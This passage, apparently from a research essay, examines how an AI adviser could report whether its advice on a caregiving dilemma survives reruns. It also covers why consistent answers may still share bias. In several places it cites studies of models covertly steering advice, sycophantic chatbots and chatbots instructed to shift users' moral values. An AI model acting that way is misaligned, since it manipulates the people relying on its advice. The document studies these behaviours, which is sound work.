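This takes perhaps half a minute to read. Owen learns that the usual conclusion changes with the order, and he can ask himself which side he heard last. But he may now distrust the last argument, even if it was good, or assume that only the order mattered, when the persona also made a 20-point difference. He may also forget that the test measured the order's effect on a simulation, not on him.

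The third report puts the strongest path to each conclusion side by side:

| Leaving your job | Keeping your job |
|---|---|
| Your mother is afraid of having strangers in the house. With a relative at home full time, 80 in 100 people at her stage are still living at home a year later, and 20 are not. You would have this time with her while she still knows you. | Your salary would pay for carers who could also cover the nights. People who gave up work to care for a parent describe broken sleep and a long struggle to find another job. You could still spend your evenings and weekends with her. |

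This is the only one of the three that gives Owen reasons to weigh. It also takes the longest to read, particularly if each column contains a full path. Two equal columns may make the runs look evenly split when nearly all of them ended the same way.

The "strongest" path to a conclusion could mean the path that most often led to it. For leaving, that path has a supportive adviser, gain wording and the arguments for leaving last, and it ended in "leave" 95% of the time. Replaying it would expose Owen to the same irrelevant influences that the test was meant to detect. The table above therefore keeps the arguments, drops the adviser's remarks and gives the figures both ways.

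An adviser that writes both columns may favour one of them. *Advising or Convincing? Language Models Covertly Steer Advice Toward Their Own Opinions* (2026) used test questions that came with two opposing stances of similar length and tone. Matching the columns in the same way is a sensible precaution. Both columns could still leave out something Owen cares about, since *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that language models draw on a narrower set of values than people do when a dilemma divides opinion. People other than the tester should check the columns, as they check the pool of arguments.

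Owen may be more willing to read the case against his preferred option if it appeals to his own values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. When asked which adviser they would consult, participants most often chose the one that argued from their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. They chose it 40% of the time, about 8 percentage points more often than the adviser that matched both their values and the expected decision. So if Owen cares most about his mother, the case for keeping his job should explain what his salary could do for her. The study did not test whether the advice helped people decide.

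### How people respond to uncertainty and disagreement

No published study appears to have tested robustness scores for value-laden advice. The closest experiments mostly use factual questions, where researchers can tell whether people relied on the AI too much.

People tend to trust AI answers too much when the answers give no indication of uncertainty. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people and three older models. GPT-3.5's internal confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People who read its explanations scored only 0.59. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the side-by-side report might reassure Owen just because it is long.

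Steyvers and colleagues also varied the wording, from "I am sure" to "I am not sure". In the cases they selected because the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Owen might likewise learn from a good report how far to trust the adviser without making a better decision.

More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions and AI answers with different displays of uncertainty. A single score for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers without making them agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step of the reasoning made them less likely to check other sources, and highlighting uncertain words made them agree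 with the AI more. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. This is a reason not to give Owen all six entries of the profile.

Visible disagreement seems to have a stronger effect. In the Nobel experiment, when everything people read agreed, 54 of the 57 whose first guess differed from the AI's answer adopted it. When three passages disagreed, 38 of 54 adopted the majority answer. Two conflicting passages also improved people's understanding of the text, but three did not, which mildly supports showing Owen only two cases. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. By contrast, *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found no significant change in how people perceived a system when it displayed several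 responses, although some participants used agreement between the responses as a check.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested a case closer to Owen's 60–40 split. They had 348 people make predictions, for example about a stranger's income, with advice from one, three or five AIs. With three AIs, people who were right kept their answer in 21% to 42% of cases, depending on the task, when all three contradicted them, and in 60% to 75% when one AI dissented from the wrong majority. With five AIs, advice improved accuracy when four agreed but not when they split three to two, which is Owen's 60–40. So a near-even split may confuse him when it should show him that the question is close.

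Agreement may influence users less on questions of value. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports a group-chat experiment with 127 people in which three AIs that all disagreed with a participant shifted opinions faster and further on factual claims than on value-based ones. But *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five influenced people even when it came without an argument. Giving users only the figure of 60% might therefore influence them as a recommendation would.

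A company may worry that admitting uncertainty will lose it users' trust. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that people told about numerical uncertainty became less confident in the number but didn't lose trust in its source. Owen's case is different because dependence on order can be a fault in the adviser, so he could reasonably trust it less.

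Owen also won't learn from experience how much weight to give the score. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance to the quality of an adviser only when they were told the right answers. Owen won't get that feedback, because he will never see what would have happened if he had chosen the other option.

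### Warnings and who sets the threshold

A developer could show a warning only when a conclusion is fragile, but general warnings about AI advice have a poor record. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less, but felt about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to make amends. The margins of error don't rule out a small benefit, but Ibrahim and colleagues reasonably warn of a "false sense of protection".

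They suggest that such labels may fail because people don't think the warning applies to them. A robustness warning could be more specific, since it would concern Owen's own question and name the factor that changed the answer, but nobody knows whether that would be enough.

Any warning needs a threshold, and a plausible one can produce many false alarms when there are few runs. Suppose the developer warns users whenever the rate of "leave" differs by 20 points or more between orders, framings or personas. If none of these had any effect and the overall rate were 60%, a test with 80 runs would still produce a warning about one time in four. At this threshold, false alarms would be rare only in a much larger test.

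The size of the shift also matters less to Owen than whether it changes the usual conclusion. After a fall from 95% to 75%, "leave" is still well ahead, but a fall from 60% to 40% reverses the majority. A better rule would require both a reversal and a shift too large to be due to chance.

The developer knows the adviser best but has an incentive to avoid warnings, and could do so by testing only near-identical paths. Users could set their own thresholds, but few would know whether 20 points is a lot. An outside body, such as a regulator or standards agency, could set the minimum range of paths to test and a warning threshold for serious decisions, and users who want more warnings could lower that threshold. The developer should generate the wording from a fixed template, because *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that language models describe probabilities in words consistently,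 but the words don't match the probabilities well.

### Before, during or after the conversation

The report is itself a step on the reflection path, so its timing can affect the endpoint.

Before the conversation, the tester has no description of Owen's situation to rerun, so an early report can only be about the adviser in general, like the banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

During the conversation, Owen could anchor on a figure of 60% instead of thinking for himself. A running tally would be worse. In some of Lee and Lee's chats, AIs that had supported the participant switched sides one after another. These participants ended up more confident on factual questions than those who had faced a single steady dissenter, perhaps because growing agreement can feel like more evidence. Seeing eighty results arrive one by one could have the same effect.

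After the conversation, Owen may be so sure of his decision that he doesn't take the report seriously. In a pilot with six people, *What Makes an Initial Reaction Ready for Discussion?* (2026) found that confidence rose from before to after in seven of nine sessions of reflection with AI and fell in none. The sample is tiny, but *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also found that access to AI advice nearly doubled people's confidence and almost stopped them from withholding judgement. "I don't know yet" may be Owen's most sensible answer, and a report that shows how evenly balanced the question is could make it easier for him to say so.

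The best time to tell Owen about robustness is probably after he has written down his own view and reasons, but before he acts. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) used a similar sequence with 62 people facing big life decisions, who wrote down all their thoughts without help before talking to an AI. A second look some weeks later may also be worthwhile. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people's moral judgements shifted after short talks with a chatbot instructed to change them, and the shifts were larger two weeks later.

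A report could also leave Owen unable to decide. *PreCare* (2025), a study of AI help with planning future medical care, quotes a participant who was frustrated and less confident after realising "that I didn't fully understand my options". That doubt may have been justified, but a report that raises doubt should also suggest what to do next, such as going over the arguments again in the opposite order or talking to someone who knows Owen's mother.

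A commenter on an online forum made an early, more ambitious suggestion. If people's preferences depend on which philosopher they meet first, one could show them this, along with several orderings of the arguments or their simulated selves' reactions to each ordering. Seeing the inconsistency might prompt a new judgement that resolves it. Another commenter doubted this, because people often settle such tensions by feeling and social pressure rather than by any principle. The new judgement could also depend on how the orderings appeared on the page. The side-by-side report also has to put one case first, so the software should choose the order at random and tell Owen that it did.

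Testers could find out which view is right by randomly assigning people facing real decisions to one of the three reports or to none. They would ask them what the figures mean, and record their choice and confidence before the report, straight after it and a month later. If people who understood the figures correctly still moved towards the majority conclusion, the report would be acting as advice.

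### Eighty copies of a private dilemma

To rerun Owen's decision, the tester needs a profile containing his mother's diagnosis, his finances and perhaps his feelings about both. The test then produces 80 conversations, which the tester may send to a second company's model for grading. In some of them, the simulated Owen may say he resents his mother or wants to quit his job regardless of her. The real Owen never said these things, but anyone who finds the transcripts might think he did.

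The developer should therefore ask Owen before running the test, remove names and unnecessary details, and delete the transcripts after counting the endpoints. Owen's consent doesn't cover his mother, who may be unable to give her own, which is another reason to include as little about her as possible. A developer could avoid most of the problem by testing invented profiles in advance and telling Owen how robust the adviser usually is on questions about care. That figure would be less relevant to him, but the developer could base it on many more runs.

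### Forethought's proposed standards

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a draft by the research organisation Forethought, offers standards for judging the three reports. Forethought wrote them for the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave, and calls its conclusions "very tentative". The draft doesn't mention robustness scores, warning thresholds or privacy.

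Forethought describes the AI as an adviser, not a decision-maker, but says it should give a recommendation if the user wants one and has supplied enough context. The AI should help people notice options they have missed, and may gently point out a bias as something anyone might face. It should raise considerations openly, without pushing, and be willing to disagree. It should question how someone is making a decision mainly when the stakes are high. Forethought's rule of thumb is whether the user would be grateful for the intervention, at the time or in hindsight.

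| Standard | Single score | Shares and main factor | Two cases side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the decision to the user | Doubtful, since Owen may take 60 as a verdict | Doubtful, since 60% may act as a recommendation | Met if the columns are balanced |
| Help the user think more clearly | Not met | Partly met, by pointing out the effect of order | Partly met, by supplying reasons |
| Point out missed options | Not met | Not met | Not met |
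| Be open about what is influencing the user | Not met | Met for order, but not for persona | Not met unless the report also mentions order |

All three fail on missed options because the test itself allowed only two. Every run asked whether Owen should leave his job within three months, so none could end with shorter hours or six months' unpaid leave. A combined report could correct this and drop the overall 60%, which is the figure he is most likely to misread:

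> A simulated version of you usually chose to leave work when it heard the arguments for leaving last, and to stay when it heard them first. This could happen to anyone. We only tested leaving and staying, so you may want to consider shorter hours too. Would you like to see the best case for each option?

This comes closest to Forethought's standards, as long as the adviser doesn't use it to avoid giving an opinion. If Owen asks what the adviser would do, it should still answer.

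### When to say nothing

If someone asks which of two films to watch tonight, the answer may well depend on which one the adviser describes last. This hardly matters, because when such a small change can reverse a choice, the person would often enjoy both options about equally, and a mistake wastes only one evening. Rerunning the conversation eighty times and explaining the effect of order would take more effort than it could save. Frequent warnings about trivial choices might also teach people to ignore warnings about serious ones, such as whether to leave a job.

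Forethought's draft supports this restraint, and Lee and Lee also recommend that the effort required of users match the stakes. But an adviser can misjudge the stakes. A question about which train to catch may come from someone deciding whether to visit a dying relative. The developer could leave the test off by default for everyday questions, offer it when a decision would involve serious loss or be hard to reverse, and let anyone ask for it.

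## Do stable conclusions show a person's values or a bias that every run shares?

Suppose the developer fixes the faults in Owen's adviser and repeats the test. This time all 80 runs end in "leave", whatever the order, framing or persona. Owen would probably take this to mean that leaving is what he really wants. His reasoning might go like this:

1. The runs differed in order, framing and persona, which have nothing to do with what Owen values.
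2. They all ended in "leave".
3. If Owen's values had not settled the matter, some runs would have ended in "stay".
4. So Owen's values settled the matter.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Careful design can make premise 1 reasonable, although a framing may still leak information. Premise 2 is the result of the test. Premise 3 is the weak one, because it assumes that only Owen's values could have made the runs agree. A bias shared by every run could also make them agree, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy gives the same reading whichever foot its owner puts on it first.

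A *shared bias* tilts every run in the same direction. The agreement it produces isn't evidence about the person, and adding more runs of the same kind won't reveal the bias.

### What agreement between models can show

Biologists have debated a similar problem with mathematical models. Every model of a population contains false simplifications, so a result may come from those simplifications rather than from the biology. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) recommended studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all give similar results, he called the result "robust", meaning that it depends little on the simplifications in any one model.

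His example of a robust result is that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a broad range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two habitats, a model with a continuous range of environments and a simple genetic model.

He also describes a case where agreement between models is misleading. In two quite different models, a higher growth rate leads to a smaller average population. They agree because they share a flaw. The growth rate in both also controls how fast a population crashes once it is too large, which nobody meant the term to include. Adding deaths from an outside predator to the simpler model can reverse the result.

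In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised robustness analysis as a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances, according to *Robustness Analysis*, which responds with a new account of the method. They also thought robustness lacked a proper definition, according to Bycroft's *Going Outside the Model* (2010).

The complaint that robustness is nonempirical also applies to Owen's test. Building a third model of a population doesn't involve observing any more animals, and the eightieth run of a simulated Owen adds no fact about the real Owen that wasn't in his profile. All the runs ended in "leave", which would prove that this conclusion reflects Owen's values if the tester knew that at least one run was free of bias, but nobody knows that.

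Levins's method still shows that a result doesn't depend on the details that varied, so it must depend on something the models have in common. Owen can likewise conclude that his 80 endpoints depend on something the runs have in common. His values are one candidate, and there are at least four others.

### Where a shared bias could come from

One possible source of shared bias is the model's training. The adviser in Owen's test reads from a script, but a language model plays Owen. If its training text contains many accounts of people who regret missing a parent's last years and few of people who regret losing a pension, the simulated Owen may lean towards leaving on every path.

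The pool of arguments can also bias every run in the same way. If nobody thought of the good care home near Owen's office when choosing the eight arguments, reordering them won't add it.

The grader can also bias every result in the same direction. Suppose the simulated Owen ends with "I need to be there for her more." A man who planned only to cut his hours might say this too, but a grader that classifies it as a decision to leave work will make the same classification in every run that ends this way.

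The last source of shared bias is Owen himself. If he described his situation after a week of broken sleep, when he hated his job, all 80 runs start from that mood. His upbringing is harder to classify. His parents may have taught him that a good son looks after his mother himself, which could be a bias or one of the values the test is meant to find. Carlsmith gives the example of a woman who feels passionate about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend. By that standard, Owen's upbringing biases him only if he would reject its influence once he saw it.

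### Wrong answers that survive every rerun

Researchers can check how far to trust stable answers by using questions whose answers they know, unlike the question of whether Owen should leave his job.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing the text or adding irrelevant material, and wrote three versions of each alteration. The models were wrong in 2,014 of 23,170 results. In 1,213 of those (60%), the model's answers scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for consistency. In 78% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. This was true of all the consistent errors where the alteration only reordered or relabelled the options.

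The two models also tended to get the same questions wrong. Among 4,264 comparable results, both were consistently wrong in 159, whereas about 45 shared errors would be expected if the models erred independently. The 45 appears to cover shared errors of any kind, of which there were 282, so comparing it with 159 probably understates the overlap. But two models can both get a hard question wrong without sharing a bias, and the calculation doesn't adjust for difficulty. The same question can also count several times, once for each kind of alteration. This study therefore can't show how much of the overlap comes from shared bias.

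Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from three versions of GPT-4.1. They asked each difficult science or maths question 50 times. The majority answer was more likely to be right when more of the 50 answers agreed, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. The full GPT-4.1 was the most consistent. On 77% of the science questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and about as accurate.

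Part of that agreement came from a tendency to pick certain positions in the list. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions tested. Reruns that vary the order would therefore have caught some of these errors, which exact repeats miss. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and it answered without reasoning in writing first. When the mini version did reason first, the share of wrong answers among its high-agreement cases fell from 39% to 28%.

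In a small follow-up, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those 15, about twice as many as expected by chance. The answer key may have been wrong for a few of the questions, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct.

Using a larger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further answers all meant the same as the original wrong one. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. A method that looks for disagreement between answers detected inconsistent errors well, but was roughly as good as guessing for self-consistent ones.

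Tan and colleagues also found that two models rarely shared these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. This may not contradict what Zhang and colleagues found, because 9.6% could still be more than chance would produce. Tan and colleagues also asked for short answers about trivia and science, which can be wrong in many ways, whereas most of the finance questions had only a few options.

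In *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each had to pick the 20 most important genes from the same table of borderline cases. Each model repeated its own list in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the statistical reference exactly, GPT-5.2's had little overlap with it and Claude's had none. Someone who saw only the ten identical lists from each model could not have told which list to trust.

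### Consistency is still a good sign

Stability still has some value as evidence. The figures from Zhang and colleagues imply that about 6% of consistent answers were wrong, compared with about 34% of inconsistent ones. Most errors were consistent only because the great majority of answers were consistent.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found a similar gap when four models used search tools to answer each of 200 questions ten times. On questions where a model took at most two different routes across its ten runs, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. On questions where it took four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time. Hard questions cause both more varied routes and more mistakes, and controlling for difficulty weakened the link between the two in three models and removed it in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

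Mehta also tried accepting an answer only when three runs agreed. This raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points in three of the four models, but left roughly four in ten questions unanswered. The rule could not detect errors on the 5.5% to 10% of questions that a model consistently got wrong. These made up 61% of the errors of Claude, the most consistent model, but only 25% of the errors of Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent. So a consistent adviser may make fewer mistakes than an inconsistent one, but reruns will miss a larger share of its mistakes.

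### How many independent runs are 80 runs worth?

If errors tend to occur together, each extra run adds less information than the one before. A formula from survey sampling estimates how many independent runs would be as informative as $n$ correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Here $r$ is the average correlation between the errors of two runs. If $r$ is 0.3, Owen's 80 runs are equivalent to $80/(1+79\times0.3)$, or about 3.2, independent runs. Five runs are equivalent to about 2.3 independent runs, and a thousand to only 3.3, because the equivalent number can never exceed $1/r$.

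This makes a majority much weaker evidence. The earlier 48–32 vote for leaving would give odds of more than 600 to 1 if the advisers were independent, but only about 1.3 to 1 if their votes together are worth 3.2 independent ones.

Measured correlations between AI models' errors are often higher than 0.3. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of nine independent voters with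 the same accuracy. Kohli found that differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

Adding models hardly helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same kinds of task and still got only 2.0 to 2.2 votes. The figure depends on what is measured, though. The 32 models were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people when judged by how closely the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, and 4.2 to 6.5 when judged by the variety of their errors. *RoPoLL* (2026), another paper on panels of AI judges, reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71. A correlation of 0.49 would cap a panel of any size at 2.0 votes, and one of 0.71 would cap it at 1.4.

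These figures describe different models answering the same question, whereas Owen's runs all use one model, so his correlation could well be higher. But nobody can measure it, because that would require knowing which answers are correct. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which deals with one model judging the same items repeatedly, calculates the correlation separately for items that really are correct and items that really are incorrect. If the two were mixed, a model that always judged correctly would seem to have highly correlated runs, although its runs would agree only because they were all right.

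In the same way, two runs for Owen should agree if both respond to his values. Only agreement that his values don't explain is a sign of shared error. Measuring that agreement requires knowing his values, so the 0.3 is an assumption.

### What carries over to questions without an answer key?

Agreement between runs is a good sign on factual questions partly because there are usually many possible wrong answers. Runs that make mistakes tend to give different answers, while those that reach the right answer agree even if they took different routes. Owen's question has only two answers, so runs that get it wrong all give the same one. If a bias favours leaving, every run that goes wrong because of it ends in "leave".

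The models also got 91% of the finance results right overall, so an answer was likely to be right even before anyone checked whether it was stable. No comparable figure exists for decisions like Owen's. Zhang and colleagues sensibly recommend checking a small sample with known answers before relying on consistency in a new field, but someone testing personal advice has no such sample.

So the percentages from finance don't apply to advice about a parent, but the main warning does, because a bias that survives reordering and paraphrasing in one could survive them in the other. Disagreement between runs is also informative even when no correct answer is known. If swapping the order of the arguments reverses Owen's conclusion, then his values, at least as his profile described them, did not determine that conclusion on their own.

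Some invented probabilities show how little unanimity can add. Suppose Owen starts out thinking it equally likely that his values or a shared bias would settle the runs. If his values do, the chance that all 80 runs agree is 0.9. If a bias does, the chance is 0.8, because a bias holds the runs together almost as well. The probability that his values are responsible, given that the runs all agreed, is then

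$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.8}\approx0.53$$

After 80 unanimous runs, his estimate has moved from 50% to 53%. To tell the two explanations apart, he needs a result that would be likely under one and unlikely under the other.

### Tests that can separate values from bias

Five tests could provide such a result. None of them covers all four sources of bias.

| Test | Model's training | Pool of arguments | Grader | Owen's upbringing or mood |
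|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person with opposed values | Strong leans only | Strong leans only | Strong leans only | No |
| An adviser with a planted lean | Shows whether an adviser's lean could decide the result | No | No | No |
| No adviser | Yes, if real people take part | Yes | No | No |
| Another model family | Only biases the families don't share | No | Only if the grader changes too | No |
| Later endorsement | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mood, but probably not upbringing |

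The most informative check is probably to run the same 80 paths for a person with opposed values. Martin is an invented man with the same job, savings and family situation as Owen, but he cares most about his work and believes that trained carers would look after his mother better than he could. Martin's runs should usually end in "stay" if Owen's reflect his values, and in the same conclusion as Owen's if a bias produced it.

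Suppose the chance that the conclusion changes for Martin is 0.9 if values are responsible and 0.1 if bias is. If it does change, the probability that Owen's values settled his runs rises from 53% to

$$\frac{0.9\times0.9}{0.9\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}\approx0.91$$

If it doesn't change, the probability falls to 11%. One well-chosen comparison is worth far more than another thousand runs for Owen.

But the 0.1 is realistic only for a strong bias. Suppose that without any bias Owen would score 45 out of 100 for leaving and Martin 20, and that a shared bias adds 10 points to both. Owen finishes on 55 and leaves, and Martin finishes on 30 and stays. The system appears to pass the test, although Owen would have stayed without the bias. If a biased system would change its conclusion for Martin half the time, the 91% drops to 67%. The tester could try a series of profiles between the two men to find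 where the conclusion switches, but someone would have to decide where it ought to switch. A language model may also play Martin as a caricature who ignores his mother altogether, which would make the test too easy to pass.

To test **a planted lean**, the tester secretly makes one version of the adviser favour keeping the job, for example through the remarks between the arguments. If the simulated Owen still decides to leave in every run, a lean of that strength is not enough to reverse his conclusion. If he now decides to stay in every run, the original agreement meant little, because he would have reached whatever conclusion the adviser favoured. A planted lean may be cruder than a natural one and so easier to resist. The test also deceives the user, which is harmless in a simulation but hard to justify with someone who is about to resign.

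**A group without an adviser** shows what people conclude when they think alone. If people like Owen leave work about as often without the adviser, the adviser probably isn't producing that conclusion. A difference is harder to interpret, because the adviser could have biased people or helped them think better by considering more reasons.

**Another model family** helps to the extent that its biases differ. Correlations between families are high, so the benefit may be small. But Tan and colleagues improved their detection of self-consistent errors by adding internal signals from a second model, and larger models from a different family seemed to help most. Choosing models on accuracy alone may also be a mistake. Li and colleagues made their panels more varied and slightly more accurate by replacing at most two members. The models they removed were among the six most accurate but largely duplicated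 others, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. Using different models does not correct any bias in the pool of arguments, because they all read the same pool.

For **later endorsement**, the tester asks Owen some months later whether he still agrees with the conclusion. This is the only one of the five that involves consulting Owen again, and it can reveal that he wrote his profile in an unusual mood. But someone who has resigned has a motive to believe that resigning was right. It is better to ask him before he acts and to tell him what may have influenced him, since he can only reject an influence he knows about.

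### Six models that influence people in similar ways

*DeliberationBench*, a test of how AI models change people's political views, shows how the same agreement can support two competing interpretations. Its standard is the *deliberative poll*, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. The organisers measure participants' opinions before and after the process.

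*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) took 65 proposals from four such polls and had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six models. Three quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic, such as tax reform, and the rest discussed travel. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls among those who discussed their topic, but not among those who discussed travel, so merely chatting to an AI can't explain the match.

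The six models came from six different companies, and the researchers found no significant overall difference in how they influenced people. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt call this "an encouraging result" in their blog post *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* It eases the worry that one company's model pulls its users in a peculiar direction, but a bias common to all six would produce the same result. The paper mentions earlier work in which models' political biases were highly correlated. The study could also have missed small differences, since only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model.

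The match with the polls is better evidence than the match between models, because talking to other people is very different from talking to a chatbot. But experts had to choose what went into the briefing material, and the models have probably learnt from similar sources. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can choose such material from a neutral standpoint.

The match also held only for the averages. In the original polls on US policy, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together, but in the AI conversations they did not. The researchers suspect that models tell people what they want to hear, but haven't confirmed this. Kroner Dale and colleagues add that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They also have to assume that a second random sample of citizens would have changed their minds in much the same way, and so that the polls'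 own results don't depend much on the path of deliberation.

Owen has no such standard to borrow, because nobody holds deliberative polls on whether he should leave his job.

### Is there anything for a bias to distort?

The argument so far assumes that Owen's values existed before the runs, and that the runs either reflect those values or fail to. Some philosophers would reject that assumption.

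On the view that ideal reflection makes things valuable for a person, the conclusion that every good path of reflection reaches is what Owen values, and there is no further fact about his values for a bias to hide. But this applies only to good paths, so it doesn't justify inferring his values from his 80 runs. Those were short conversations between a script and a simulation, all using the same eight arguments, and they fall well short of ideal reflection.

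People may instead construct their values while they reflect. Stable conclusions would then show that the conversation creates the same preference every time. Owen might accept this, since his family and friends have also shaped what he cares about, but he would want to know who designed the conversation.

That raises the problem of telling legitimate influence from manipulation. Carlsmith considers the suggestion that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked regardless of its content. An adviser that could talk Owen into either decision would fail this standard, and the planted lean is a way to test whether it could. But some ordinary attachments fail the standard too. Owen would have loved whichever mother had raised him, and that doesn't make his love for her a bias.

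Owen's later endorsement would be a weak test of whether the influence was legitimate. Carlsmith thinks this kind of self-ratification is too easy to produce. Anyone able to brainwash a person into caring only about making paperclips could probably also convince them that they had seen the light. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Its readers approve of the change afterwards, but their approval doesn't settle whether an altruist should read the book.

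He still thinks agreement can count for something. A person's possible idealised selves may disagree about a lot, but hardly any would want to devote their life to eating bricks. If nearly all of them reject something, it is probably a mistake for the actual person too, and their shared verdict may deserve deference even though no single self has the final say. On different paths, Owen might reach different conclusions about resigning but always reject moving his mother to a cheap home hours away. He could learn this from a test that recorded more than "leave" or "stay". But the selves would have to differ in more than the order in which they heard eight arguments, or their agreement would again show little.

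Carlsmith also denies that complete convergence would bind anyone. When a friend was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could still reject that self. Owen could likewise accept that every good path leads to leaving his job and still decide to stay. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out answer to what would stop such a choice from being arbitrary, but he expects that it would at least differ from picking between two identical options, because Owen would not be indifferent.
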